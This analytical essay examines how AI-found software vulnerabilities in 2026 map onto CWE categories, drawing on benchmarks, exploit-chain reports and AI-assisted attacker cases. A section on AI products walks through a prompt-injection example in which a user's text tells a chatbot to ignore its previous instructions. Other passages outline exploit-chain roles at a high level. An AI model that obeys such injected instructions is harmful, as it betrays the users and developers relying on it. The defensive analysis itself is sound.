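Logic and access-control flaws give no such signal. Suppose an agent finds that a receptionist at a clinic can open patients' psychiatric notes. The software runs normally, and the code doesn't show whether this is a serious flaw or the clinic wants receptionists to file those notes. Someone who knows the clinic's rules has to decide, and that person's time is much scarcer than computing power.

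In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They had concentrated on memory corruption because it was relatively easy to validate, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. A sample collected this way will contain a great deal of memory corruption even if the model is equally good at finding every kind of weakness.

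The signal also speeds up the search. When Anthropic tried Opus 4.6 on the Firefox browser, the model reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine after twenty minutes. By the time staff had validated that flaw and filed a report, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic eventually sent Firefox's developers 112 bug reports from the model, all of them genuine. Maintainers who have received a run of accurate reports are more likely to act on the next one, so memory errors probably also get CVE records more easily once found.

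Fuzzers rely on crashes too, so crashes alone can't explain why AI finds memory errors that fuzzers missed. The difference is in how an agent arrives at the input that causes the crash. One of the February flaws was in CGIF, a library for writing GIF images. The library assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. GIF's compression method keeps a fixed-size table of patterns from earlier in the data, and when the table fills up, it inserts a "clear" marker into the output. An attacker can force this to happen so that the compressed data become larger than the original and overflow the buffer.

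This flaw would be hard for a fuzzer to find because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations. Even tests that ran every line and every branch of the library could miss it. Claude worked out from its understanding of the compression method that the assumption could fail, and wrote an input that proved it. An agent can thus choose an input by reasoning and use the crash to confirm the result. Fuzzers also use crashes to detect bugs but lack this reasoning, which makes the excess of memory corruption less surprising.

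A separate filter may help explain Google's risk ratings. In Anthropic's procedure for Mythos Preview, the model first scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and the agents start with the highest-scoring files. A file that interprets raw data from the internet would score 5. At the end, another copy of the model checks whether each reported flaw is real and "interesting", which removes real but minor flaws that would affect hardly anyone. Anthropic then sends the most severe flaws to human reviewers first. If other companies work similarly, many low-risk flaws never reach the public record, and the published flaws will look more serious than the full set the agents found.

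### Where the agents look

The choice of software may matter even more than the crash signal. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues give four reasons, roughly in order of importance, why the flaws they describe are mainly memory errors. The first is that critical software, such as operating systems and browsers, is written in C and C++. The second is that people have audited this software so often that the remaining flaws make a good test of a model. Ease of verification is third, and the team's own experience with memory corruption is fourth.

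An invented example shows how much the choice of target could change the mix of weaknesses found. It compares a general pool of flaws, 28 per cent of them from C and C++ projects, with a pool from AI systems that mostly search such projects. Memory corruption is assumed to make up 60 per cent of the flaws in C and C++ projects and 2 per cent of the flaws in all other projects, whether a person or an AI system searches.

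| Invented example | General pool | AI pool |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws from C/C++ projects | 28% | 83% |
| Memory corruption from C/C++ projects | 0.28 × 60% = 16.8% | 0.83 × 60% = 49.8% |
| Memory corruption from other projects | 0.72 × 2% = 1.4% | 0.17 × 2% = 0.3% |
| Memory corruption in the whole pool | 18.2% | 50.1% |

The totals almost exactly match Securin's summary figures of 18.4 and 50.1 per cent, even though the AI systems in the example have no special ability to find memory errors and differ only in where they look.

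The same two pools also give shares for injection close to those Securin found. If injection never occurred in C and C++ projects and made up 32 per cent of flaws elsewhere, it would account for 23.0 per cent of the general pool and 5.4 per cent of the AI pool. Securin found 23.0 and 4.2 per cent, and the difference in the AI pool is about two flaws in a sample of 186.

The inputs are fictional and were chosen to fit Securin's figures, so the match doesn't prove that the real pools look like this. But it shows that Securin's comparison could produce the same result whether an AI system is unusually good at finding memory corruption or people mostly run it on C code. A better test would compare AI's finds with everyone else's in the same projects over the same period.

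Some data suggest that the mix of weaknesses depends on the choice of target. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) collected 95 flaws that AISLE's system had found in eight open-source projects. Forty-five were in C projects, 26 in PHP and 24 in JavaScript. The most frequent label was cross-site scripting, with nine flaws, followed by SQL injection and incorrect authorization with eight each. Memory errors were mostly in the C projects, SQL injection in PHP, and access-control failures in the web applications. AI systems also found the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, but the mix there was very different, with memory errors making up 65 of the 95 records published as of early November.

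The eight projects don't represent all software, or even all of AISLE's work. Simecek and colleagues, who work for or with AISLE, chose projects with at least five finds that they could study in a single version of the code. For a wider comparison, they refer readers to a daily census of AI-found flaws that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley maintain. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's dashboard shows that AI doesn't always find the same mix of weaknesses.

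*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing, comes closer to holding the software tested constant. It compares 13 large US firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not use it. Each firm's disclosures before the launch serve as its baseline, so differences between firms' software matter less. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled their disclosures. They published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and about twice as many that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password.

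Dangerous flaws increased at nearly the same rate as the total. High-impact flaws probably became a slightly larger share, but flaws open to remote attack without a password did not. This change is much smaller than the one in Google's figures, which suggests that a good part of Google's gap comes from where researchers point their agents. However, the two studies measure different things. Mosk counts all of a firm's disclosures, not only those credited to AI, and severity is an imperfect stand-in for weakness type. A firm can also choose which of its own products to search first.

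Mosk also found that independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws to vendors, moved away from software that the new model had already reached. Once the Glasswing firms had the model, researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, while their reports about other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. This complicates every comparison between AI and human finds, because the people in the comparison group changed their targets. If they moved from operating systems to, say, website plug-ins, the human-found mix would shift towards injection, and AI's finds would look more unusual without any change in what AI found.

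The new mix still matters to the people who install patches, because a company that runs nginx has to deal with a memory flaw in it whatever led researchers to look there. But forecasts based on the current proportions are unreliable, because those proportions depend on which software was searched. Once agents have worked through the best-known C projects, the people running the agents may turn to hospital systems, online shops and payroll software, where injection and missing permission checks are more common. A defender who had replaced MITRE's 2025 ranking with Securin's percentages could then be relying on an outdated mix again.

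### Results on CWE-bench

A benchmark avoids much of the problem with targets because its designers decide what there is to find. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven AI models on the same 250 tasks, covering 185 CWE entries and eight programming languages. For each task, the researchers inserted new vulnerabilities into a real open-source project. They give the agent the code and a description of who might attack it, but do not tell it what the weakness is, where it is or how many places contain it.

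The agent has an hour to find and repair the flaw, without internet access. A repair passes only if an automatic test shows that it blocks the researchers' exploits and that the program's normal functions still work. Each agent makes four independent attempts at every task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed on 67 per cent of its attempts and solved 79 per cent of the tasks at least once.

The researchers sorted the weaknesses into ten broad groups of their own. The two hardest were "trust boundaries and request handling", where the best agent passed 58.3 per cent of the time and the average agent 44.7 per cent, and "authentication and sessions", where the figures were 59.8 and 46.5 per cent. Cryptography and supply-chain weaknesses were among the easiest, with best scores of 79.5 and 77.8 per cent. No single model led in every group.

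The type of weakness affects how well agents perform. The poor results on authentication fit the idea that agents do worse when they have to work out who should be allowed to do what. Agents handled cryptographic mistakes well, even though these, like authentication flaws, seldom cause a crash. A plausible reason is that cryptography has published rules, so an agent can recognise a missing signature check without knowing anything about the company's business.

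These differences are too small to explain Securin's figures. In Securin's summary, the AI-found flaws have about twelve memory-corruption labels for every injection label, roughly fifteen times the ratio of 0.8 for 2026 as a whole. On CWE-bench, the best score in the hardest group is 58.3 per cent, so the best scores in any two groups differ by less than a factor of two. Even if agents had a real advantage with memory errors, most of the fifteenfold difference would have to come from something else, such as the choice of target or the ease of confirming a crash.

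CWE-bench has limits as evidence on this question. It scores finding and repairing together, so an agent that finds a flaw but writes a bad repair gets no credit. A task also counts as a failure if the model's safety filter refuses it. Some groups are small, such as "trust boundaries", which has only 18 tasks, so each task is worth more than five percentage points of the group's score. Collinear AI, the company behind the benchmark, builds evaluations and training environments for agents, which gives it a reason to emphasise gaps in their abilities.

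Inserted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones that have survived years of review. The best CWE-bench score by language was 75.0 per cent, in C and C++, against 58.6 per cent in Python. Simecek and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested whether ten small, cheap models could rediscover AISLE's 95 real flaws in files the researchers had chosen. The median model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript, 63 per cent of those in PHP and 31 per cent of those in C. The pattern held for authentication and authorization flaws alone, where an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each flaw in JavaScript, against 3.0 in C.

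Simecek and colleagues suspect that C flaws are harder for agents to find because they often depend on conditions that build up over many function calls, outside the file the model is reading. Stronger models may cope better with this. But if real flaws in C are harder to find, a special ability to find memory corruption explains even less of its abundance among AI's finds. People are spending far more effort on C code, and a crash lets them confirm that a flaw is real and keep the finding.

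The reliance on crashes as a signal has also shaped the benchmarks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that several earlier tests of defensive agents covered only memory errors in C and C++, where a memory checker can check the results, and omitted access-control, authentication and logic flaws. To include those flaws, they had to write exploits and functional tests for each task and review every task by hand. Few ordinary software projects have anything comparable for their own permission rules, so a person still has to judge whether what an agent reports there is an access-control flaw.

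## The view that AI exposes weaknesses the list does not describe

Memory checkers and benchmarks test for known kinds of mistake. The boldest view of the 2026 surge is that AI systems also find kinds nobody has described, and that CWE will need new entries for them.

The argument is that for decades people mostly found the weaknesses that fuzzers and static analysers could detect, plus those that human reviewers had time to find. A language model can also compare what a program does with what its developer seems to have intended, so it may find kinds of mistake that the older tools missed.

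CWE also has less detail in this area, where language models have the clearest advantage over older tools. MITRE acknowledges in *Business Logic Errors* that flaws in business processes and sequences of actions "are not as well-represented in CWE" as weaknesses in memory management or input validation.

People who hold this view can also explain why the statistics show so few new types. Analysts filling in a CVE record usually pick from existing CWE entries, so a strange flaw gets the nearest familiar label. MITRE warns analysts not to "force" a flaw into a specific entry, which suggests that some do. Counting labels therefore can't refute the view, so testing it requires comparing individual flaws with the entries.

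### Four things that can be new

People who call an AI discovery "new" may mean that the mistake is new, or the method of finding it, the method of exploiting it, or the product that contains it. Some older examples show that these kinds of newness affect the CWE list differently.

| What is new | Example | Effect on CWE |
|---|---|---|
| Type of mistake | A chip behaves differently from the simulation its designers tested | New entry, CWE-1461 |
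| Technique for finding | Fuzzers find buffer overflows that reviewers missed | None |
| Technique for exploiting | Attackers reuse fragments of a program's own code to get around a defence against stack overflows | None; the mistake is still CWE-121 |
| Kind of product | Interactive websites make cross-site scripting possible | An entry for the new mistake, CWE-79 |

MITRE added the chip entry in October 2026. A working group of hardware specialists developed it, and AI helped draft parts of the work. The bold view predicts that AI systems will discover kinds of mistakes that people had missed, which is different from helping to draft an entry.

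### The two-factor login bypass

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals had a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. The attackers still needed a valid username and password, but the flaw removed this safeguard against stolen passwords.

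The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks this may have stopped them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the maker has issued a patch, and the criminals' mistakes in implementing the attack probably also hindered them.

The script contained tutorial-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, though Google has high confidence that AI helped with both.

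Google traced the flaw to a "trust assumption" that a developer had hard-coded, creating an exception to the tool's rule about the second factor. Google has not published the source code, but an invented example shows how this could happen. A program asks everyone for a code from their phone unless a request carries a marker identifying it as coming from the company's backup service. The developer assumed that only the backup service would send the marker. If an attacker with a stolen password adds the marker to a request, the program does not ask for the phone code.

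A fuzzer or a static analyser with ordinary rules would not detect this flaw, but a reader who understands what the second factor is for could see it fairly quickly. Proponents of the bold view expect language models to reason this way.

The flaw had no official CWE label when the story broke. Daily Security Review's *Google GTIG Documents First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* reported that it had no CVE record and that Google had not named the tool. But Google's description is detailed enough to compare with the likely CWE entries.

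| Entry | Level | What it covers | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-304, missing critical step in authentication | Base | A program skips a step, which weakens its login check | Good |
| CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision | Base | A protection depends on an input that an attacker can change | Good if the attacker controlled what the tool trusted |
| CWE-302, authentication bypass by assumed-immutable data | Base | A narrower form of CWE-807, for login data the developer thought nobody could change | Good on the same condition |
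| CWE-841, improper enforcement of behavioral workflow | Class | A program doesn't make users complete steps in the required order | Loose |
| CWE-840, business logic errors | Grouping | Flaws in a product's own rules | Not allowed as a label |

The best match is MITRE's *CWE-304*, which applies whatever the trust assumption was. *CWE-807* would be more informative if the exception in Google's case worked like the backup marker. One of its examples is a medical records program that stores a cookie called "authenticated" in the user's browser after a successful login. Anyone can create that cookie themselves, and the program then shows patients' histories without checking a password. CWE-807 would not apply if the exception depended on something the attacker couldn't change, such as the type of account.

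MITRE's *CWE-841* is a looser match for Google's case, where the tool itself waived the step, because the entry is mainly about users who skip or reorder steps. In its example, a file server lets people list files before they log in.

CWE-304 doesn't record why the program skipped the step, so a developer would learn more from Google's description than from the label. But most CWE entries leave out the developer's reasoning, and this one has been on the list since its early drafts in 2006. The flaw also has close precedents. GCVE reproduces a 2024 record for WS_FTP Server, a file-transfer product whose users could skip the second factor and log in with only a username and password. The maker, Progress Software, labelled that flaw CWE-304 and CWE-290 (authentication bypass by spoofing). GCVE's *Missing Critical Step in Authentication* links 83 vulnerabilities to CWE-304, including another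 two-factor bypass, from October 2026, in the remote-access product TSplus.

The security company Cognyte reached the opposite conclusion. Its *A First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Detected in the Wild* describes semantic logic flaws as "a new vulnerability class" on the grounds that language models increasingly understand a developer's intentions and assumptions about trust. That is a good reason to think AI has brought a new technique for finding these flaws, but it has no bearing on whether the underlying mistake is new.

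The technique is also partly familiar. For CWE-807, MITRE rates manual review of source code as highly effective and automated analysis as only partly effective. People could find flaws like this by reading the code carefully, and that reading takes much less effort with a language model. For CWE-304, however, MITRE rates static analysis highly and says it can find "some instances". This seems somewhat inconsistent with Google's account of what traditional scanners miss.

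Google says that frontier models still struggle with complex authorization rules in large organisations, which fits the poor authentication scores on CWE-bench. A hard-coded exception is easier for them to find because the code contains both the rule and the exception that contradicts it.

### Logic flaws without a good label

The two-factor bypass may be too easy a test for CWE. *Business logic vulnerability*, from the web security non-profit OWASP, distinguishes business logic flaws from broken or missing security controls such as authentication. By that distinction, Google's case belongs with the broken controls. Business logic flaws in the stricter sense typically involve an attacker using ordinary features in a harmful way.

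Some of these have a good match. A shop that refunds the same order twice fits CWE-837, a Base entry for failing to ensure that an action happens only once. But a shop might award loyalty points as soon as someone buys a television, let the customer spend them immediately, and refund the television in full the next day without taking the points back. The customer has permission for every action and takes the actions in an order the shop allows. CWE-840 describes this sort of problem but is only a grouping, and none of its eight weaknesses is a good match. An analyst would probably have to choose a very broad entry.

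Analysts sometimes use CWE-840 even though the label is prohibited. vuln.today's *Business Logic Errors* lists 93 CVE records that carry it. That number doesn't measure how many flaws CWE fails to describe. It includes a faulty permission check in Huawei's software, which would fit under the access-control entries, and it leaves out any unusual logic flaws that analysts put under a familiar label.

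Among ordinary software flaws, business logic flaws give the bold view its best support, because the list lacks detail on them. But specialists recognised this gap long before AI agents started looking for vulnerabilities. MITRE's references include a 2006 article by Jeremiah Grossman on business logic flaws in Yahoo's games, and a 2010 conference paper on detecting logic flaws automatically. MITRE also reports a continuing debate about whether these flaws involve new concepts or are variations on well-known principles. If AI agents find thousands of them, MITRE will have many more examples to help it write the missing specific entries.

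Some attackers also seem to expect today's logic flaws to resemble old ones. Google saw them experimenting with an add-on for Claude based on more than 85,000 real cases that the Chinese bug-bounty platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on is meant to help the model find logic flaws it might otherwise miss. Google did not report whether it worked, so this is evidence only of what attackers expect to find.

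### Weaknesses in AI products

Products built on AI models have some weaknesses that older software could not have had. In April 2026 MITRE gathered the relevant entries into a view, CWE-1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. The view contains 17 weaknesses, and MITRE treats four of them as specific to AI technology.

| Entry | Level | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Class | A recognition system doesn't detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to fool it | A slightly changed photograph makes a system see the wrong object |
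| CWE-1426 | Base | A product doesn't properly check what a generative model produces | An assistant runs a dangerous command that the model wrote |
| CWE-1427 | Base | A product builds a prompt so that the model can't tell a user's text from the developer's instructions | A customer's message makes a chatbot ignore its rules |
| CWE-1434 | Base | A developer chooses settings that make a model's output wrong or unexpected too often | The setting for randomness is too high for a medical summary |

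CWE-1427 covers the weakness behind many prompt injection attacks. MITRE's *CWE-1427* gives the example of a web page that asks the user for two CWE numbers and inserts them into a prompt asking a chatbot to explain how the two entries differ. An attacker adds text after the second number, telling the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and write a pirate-style poem about parrots. The chatbot receives the developer's request and the attacker's text as a single prompt, and writes the poem. The poem is harmless, but the same method could extract private information. If the product runs the model's output as code, the attacker may be able to run code too.

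It is debatable how new a mistake prompt injection is. MITRE files CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, under CWE-77, command injection, because in both cases a program mixes untrusted text into an instruction. At the Class level, prompt injection is therefore a known mistake, though it occurs in a new kind of product.

There is a good argument that prompt injection is new at the Base level, because the main remedy for SQL injection, keeping the user's input separate from the command, doesn't carry over. Alie Fordyce and Kate Farris, writing for Cisco, explain that AI systems generally don't keep control and data distinct in this way. MITRE likewise says that a model often has no way to tell which part of a prompt is malicious. In the parrot example, the developer can reject anything that isn't a CWE number. An email assistant has to accept ordinary sentences, so its developer can't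 use that fix. MITRE rates cleaning up user input as a highly effective defence, which seems optimistic given its own description of the problem.

CWE-1426 concerns how the product uses the model's output. GCVE lists it directly under CWE-707, the Pillar for improper neutralization, so it has no Class-level parent as close to it as command injection is to prompt injection. In version 4.17 of the list, MITRE discouraged analysts from using *CWE-1426* to label real vulnerabilities, but it allows them to use *CWE-1434*, which covers model settings.

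Analysts have rarely used the two main entries. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* links three vulnerabilities to CWE-1426, including one in the programming tools GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 17 CVE records under CWE-1427. One of these, in a Johnson Controls installer, concerns the order in which a program searches for files and looks like a labelling error. The real number of prompt injection flaws is probably higher, partly because MITRE tells analysts that another entry may be better when the malicious text arrives through a third party, such as a web page the model reads. Even so, these labels account for very few of the more than 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

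AI vulnerability hunters did not reveal these weaknesses. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the prompt injection entry in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November. The entry cites a May 2023 paper in which researchers described such attacks on real products. The weakness types are new because the products are new, and MITRE would have had to add them to CWE even if no AI system had searched for vulnerabilities. An agent that finds a prompt injection flaw in a chatbot today has found an instance of a type CWE already lists.

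The other 13 weaknesses in the AI view are ordinary ones, such as path traversal, cross-site scripting and missing authorization. MITRE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve mistakes common in most kinds of software. But it also says that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, and it expects to update the view often. The view is currently rather untidy, since all three generative AI entries also appear in the group for general software weaknesses. More AI-specific entries seem likely, whether people or AI systems discover the need for them.

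### Weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Constantin (2026) reports that the discoveries prompted a warning that the US National Security Agency had issued three days earlier. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

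This is different from the cryptographic flaws on the AISLE and Anthropic lists. wolfSSL decrypted a message without checking its tag because its code implemented a sound method incorrectly. In the December case, a product may implement the algorithm correctly and still be insecure, so developers have to replace the algorithm wherever they have used it.

CWE already covers this in CWE-327, "Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm". The joint statement uses "weakness" for a property of an algorithm, but in CWE the weakness is a product's use of that algorithm. Suppose researchers publish a practical attack on a respected algorithm that a bank's software uses. The bank's code hasn't changed, but it now relies on a broken algorithm, so CWE-327 applies. The attack brings many more products within the scope of the entry without changing the entry.

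The same thing happened with SHA-1, an algorithm that produces a short fingerprint of a file. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. This made it much harder to defend using SHA-1 in digital signatures, but CWE already had entries for broken algorithms and weak fingerprints. Of the four kinds of novelty, this was a new technique for exploiting products that made the old mistake of relying on a broken algorithm.

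A mathematical discovery can also be absent from vulnerability records. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other was a new way to attack a version of the widely used cipher AES that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard cipher. Neither affected any production system, so there was no vulnerable product to label.

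Cryptography may suit AI systems well because some results are easy to confirm. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code, which recovers keys for a weaker version of the scheme within hours. This is about as clear as a crash and doesn't require guessing what a developer intended. Green says the AES result is harder to check because it is a subtle improvement in speed. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

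New attacks sometimes lead to new CWE entries. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack on processors that guess which instructions a program will need next and run them early. Designers had used this technique for decades to make processors faster, and the researchers showed that it could leak secrets. Designers needed to know which kinds of guessing were dangerous and how to contain them, so a warning to avoid a "broken component" would not have helped much. MITRE added several entries on the problem in 2024, including CWE-1420.

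The December discoveries could have a similar effect if they come from a design principle that several algorithms share. There is some reason to suspect this, because according to the joint statement, the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematical principles without the same weaknesses. In that case, cryptographers might need a description of the design to avoid, and CWE-327 would be too general to provide one. If the lesson is only to stop using certain algorithms, the existing entry is enough. Outsiders can't tell which is the case until the companies release more details.

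## The view that combining flaws matters more than their type

Familiar flaws can do serious damage if an attacker combines them. An unlocked garden gate, a ladder left in the shed and an upstairs window that doesn't latch are minor problems separately, but together they let a burglar into the house. Some researchers think AI matters most here because it makes it easy to combine several flaws into one working attack, even when each flaw is ordinary.

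Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that combining flaws was their main concern when they tested Claude Mythos Preview at Anthropic. The model could turn a flaw into a "primitive", a single dependable ability such as reading any part of a program's memory, and then combine primitives into a complete attack.

This view is compatible with the claim that AI finds known types of weakness. But it implies that a defender can learn fairly little about a flaw's danger from its type, because the danger depends on which other flaws an attacker can combine it with.

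### CWE chains and composites

A CWE chain occurs within a single vulnerability, and the CWE has entries for a few common chains. In CWE-680, "Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow", a program calculates how much memory to reserve, but the result is too large for the space that stores it and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. One patch to the calculation fixes the vulnerability.

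The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD is a longer CWE chain. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, the operating system checks the end of a range of acknowledged data but not the start, which resembles CWE-1285. The missing check is usually harmless, but an extreme starting value makes a later comparison overflow (CWE-190), so two mutually exclusive conditions both appear true. The system then writes through a null pointer (CWE-476) and crashes. The three mistakes form a single vulnerability because checking the start of the range would prevent the crash.

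A CWE composite also combines weaknesses within one vulnerability, but all of them must be present at the same time. Two examples are cross-site request forgery and CWE-61, which involves symbolic links (files that redirect a program to another file). A program might create a temporary file with a predictable name, in a folder that other users can change, and leave a short gap between checking the name and writing the file. During that gap, another user can create a link with the same name, and the program will overwrite whatever file the link leads to. Correcting any one of these conditions removes the vulnerability or makes it much harder to exploit.

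An exploit chain combines separate vulnerabilities, often in products from different companies. A malicious web page might exploit one flaw in Google's browser and another in Microsoft's operating system. Each flaw has its own CVE record, CWE label and patch. The attacker chose the combination, so a CWE entry would have no shared programming mistake to describe.

Listing every combination would also be impractical, because the CWE's 956 weaknesses could form about 913,000 ordered pairs and 871 million ordered triples. MITRE describes attackers' behaviour in a separate catalogue, ATT&CK, whose entries are general techniques, such as exploiting a flaw to gain higher privileges. Even perfectly accurate CWE labels would therefore leave out most of what matters on this view.

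### What each link supplies

Attackers need exploit chains because modern systems have several layers of defence, and a single flaw often gets past only one. For example, Linux can load its kernel, the core of the operating system, at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can write to the kernel's memory doesn't know what the write will change. A second flaw that lets the attacker read the memory can reveal the kernel's location. Carlini and colleagues point out that neither flaw is very useful alone when all the defences are on.

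The table below lists common roles of the links in an exploit chain that starts from a web page. The weakness types are typical examples, and other types can fill the same roles.

| Link | What the attacker gains | Defence that makes it necessary | Weakness types that can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First foothold | A way to make the browser mishandle memory | The browser's ordinary checks on web content | CWE-843, type confusion; CWE-416, use after free |
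| Knowledge of memory layout | The location of code and data | Random placement in memory | CWE-125, out-of-bounds read; CWE-908, use of uninitialized resource |
| Control of execution | A choice of what the program runs next | Protection of return addresses, and memory that can hold data but not run as code | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write; CWE-416 |
| Escape from a confined process | Access to the rest of the machine | The sandbox, which limits what a web page's process may do | CWE-416; CWE-862, missing authorization |
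| Higher privileges | Control of the operating system | The separation between users and the kernel | CWE-362, race condition; CWE-787 |

A real exploit chain may need fewer flaws, because one flaw can serve two purposes, or more if the target has extra defences. The CWE label doesn't show which purposes a flaw can serve. A use-after-free could provide the foothold, take control of execution or break out of the sandbox, depending on where it is and how much of the memory the attacker controls.

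Flaws of very different types can also do the same job. Mythos Preview found one way to learn the Linux kernel's location that involved no memory error, because the kernel deliberately gave the address to ordinary programs. An analyst who considered that flaw alone might reasonably give it a low priority, but it could let someone who already had a way to write to the kernel complete an attack.

Some targets can be compromised through a single flaw. CVE-2026-4747, which Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, let an attacker take complete control of a server over the internet without a password. FreeBSD doesn't randomise its kernel's location, and the compiler had not added the usual protection against stack overflows to the vulnerable function. The attacker also needed some identifying details about the server, which anyone could request from the server itself. How much chaining matters therefore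 depends on the defences around a flaw as well as on the attacker's skill.

### Chains in browsers and operating systems

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four vulnerabilities into a working exploit against the Linux kernel. In one, the first flaw revealed the kernel's location, the second exposed the contents of an important data structure, and the third allowed a write to memory the kernel had already freed. The model arranged memory so that this write gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

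These attacks were all local, meaning that the attacker already had an account on the machine or some other way to run programs there. The model also found many kernel flaws that somebody could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans the kernel's layered defences had kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. This shows that layers of defence could still stop a model that was good at combining flaws.

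In a separate test, Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and tried to turn each into an attack that raised a user's privileges, combining it with other flaws where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The two exploits Anthropic published from this test need a permission that most hardened machines disable.

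Browsers are harder targets because they generate machine code as they run, which makes the layout of memory unpredictable. In several browsers, Mythos Preview found flaws that let it read and write memory, and it combined them without human help. Anthropic reports that one of the model's exploits used four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

People contributed to some of the most serious results. After the model had built its first browser exploits, staff worked with it to extend them. One extended exploit let an attacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Another added a sandbox escape and a privilege flaw, which let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel if the victim merely visited a web page. Because a team of specialists worked with the model, these results don't show that a beginner could do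 the same.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, when Anthropic published the results. Software makers had not yet patched most of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports instead. A fingerprint lets outsiders confirm later that nobody has changed a report, but it doesn't show that the exploit works.

OpenAI has since reported similar abilities in GPT-6 Astra. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit chain that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user into an administrator. Experts led these assessments, and OpenAI did not name the products or say how many attempts failed.

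Tests by Irregular, an outside company that measures AI models' hacking skills, give a better idea of the limits. They covered both complete attack scenarios and the discovery of unknown flaws in real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on the attack scenarios was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests on real systems, Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

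### Results on ExploitBench

Companies choose which successes to describe, so a benchmark with a fixed set of flaws is useful. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the agent receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. The agent has 300 turns to build an exploit, with V8's normal defences switched on.

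The benchmark divides this work into 16 abilities on five levels, which resemble the first few steps of an exploit chain. The agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, extend that access beyond the sandbox, and take control of what the program runs. An automatic grader tests each ability. To test memory reading, for example, it hides a random number and checks whether the agent's code can retrieve it, so the agent gets no credit for merely claiming success.

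Mythos Preview reached the top level, running code of its choice, with 18 of the 41 flaws. The total rose to 21 when Cheng and colleagues included runs in which the test software encouraged the model to use its full budget or warned it to finish. The eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often cause a crash. None ran code of its choice under the same basic conditions as Mythos Preview, though GPT-5.5 came close with one flaw.

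The overall scores are much closer than this. Mosk gives 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, citing figures from OpenAI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Models earn credit for each ability they demonstrate, including the early ones that most models manage, so the overall scores don't show how much the models differ at the last stage, turning a flaw into an attack.

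In ExploitBench, the public models got furthest with flaws that make V8 confuse one type of object with another while running WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs. They gained no useful control over memory from flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. For Mythos Preview, the kind of flaw made little difference. This is good evidence that a flaw's type becomes a worse guide to exploitability as models improve, although the categories are specific to V8 and don't correspond to CWE entries.

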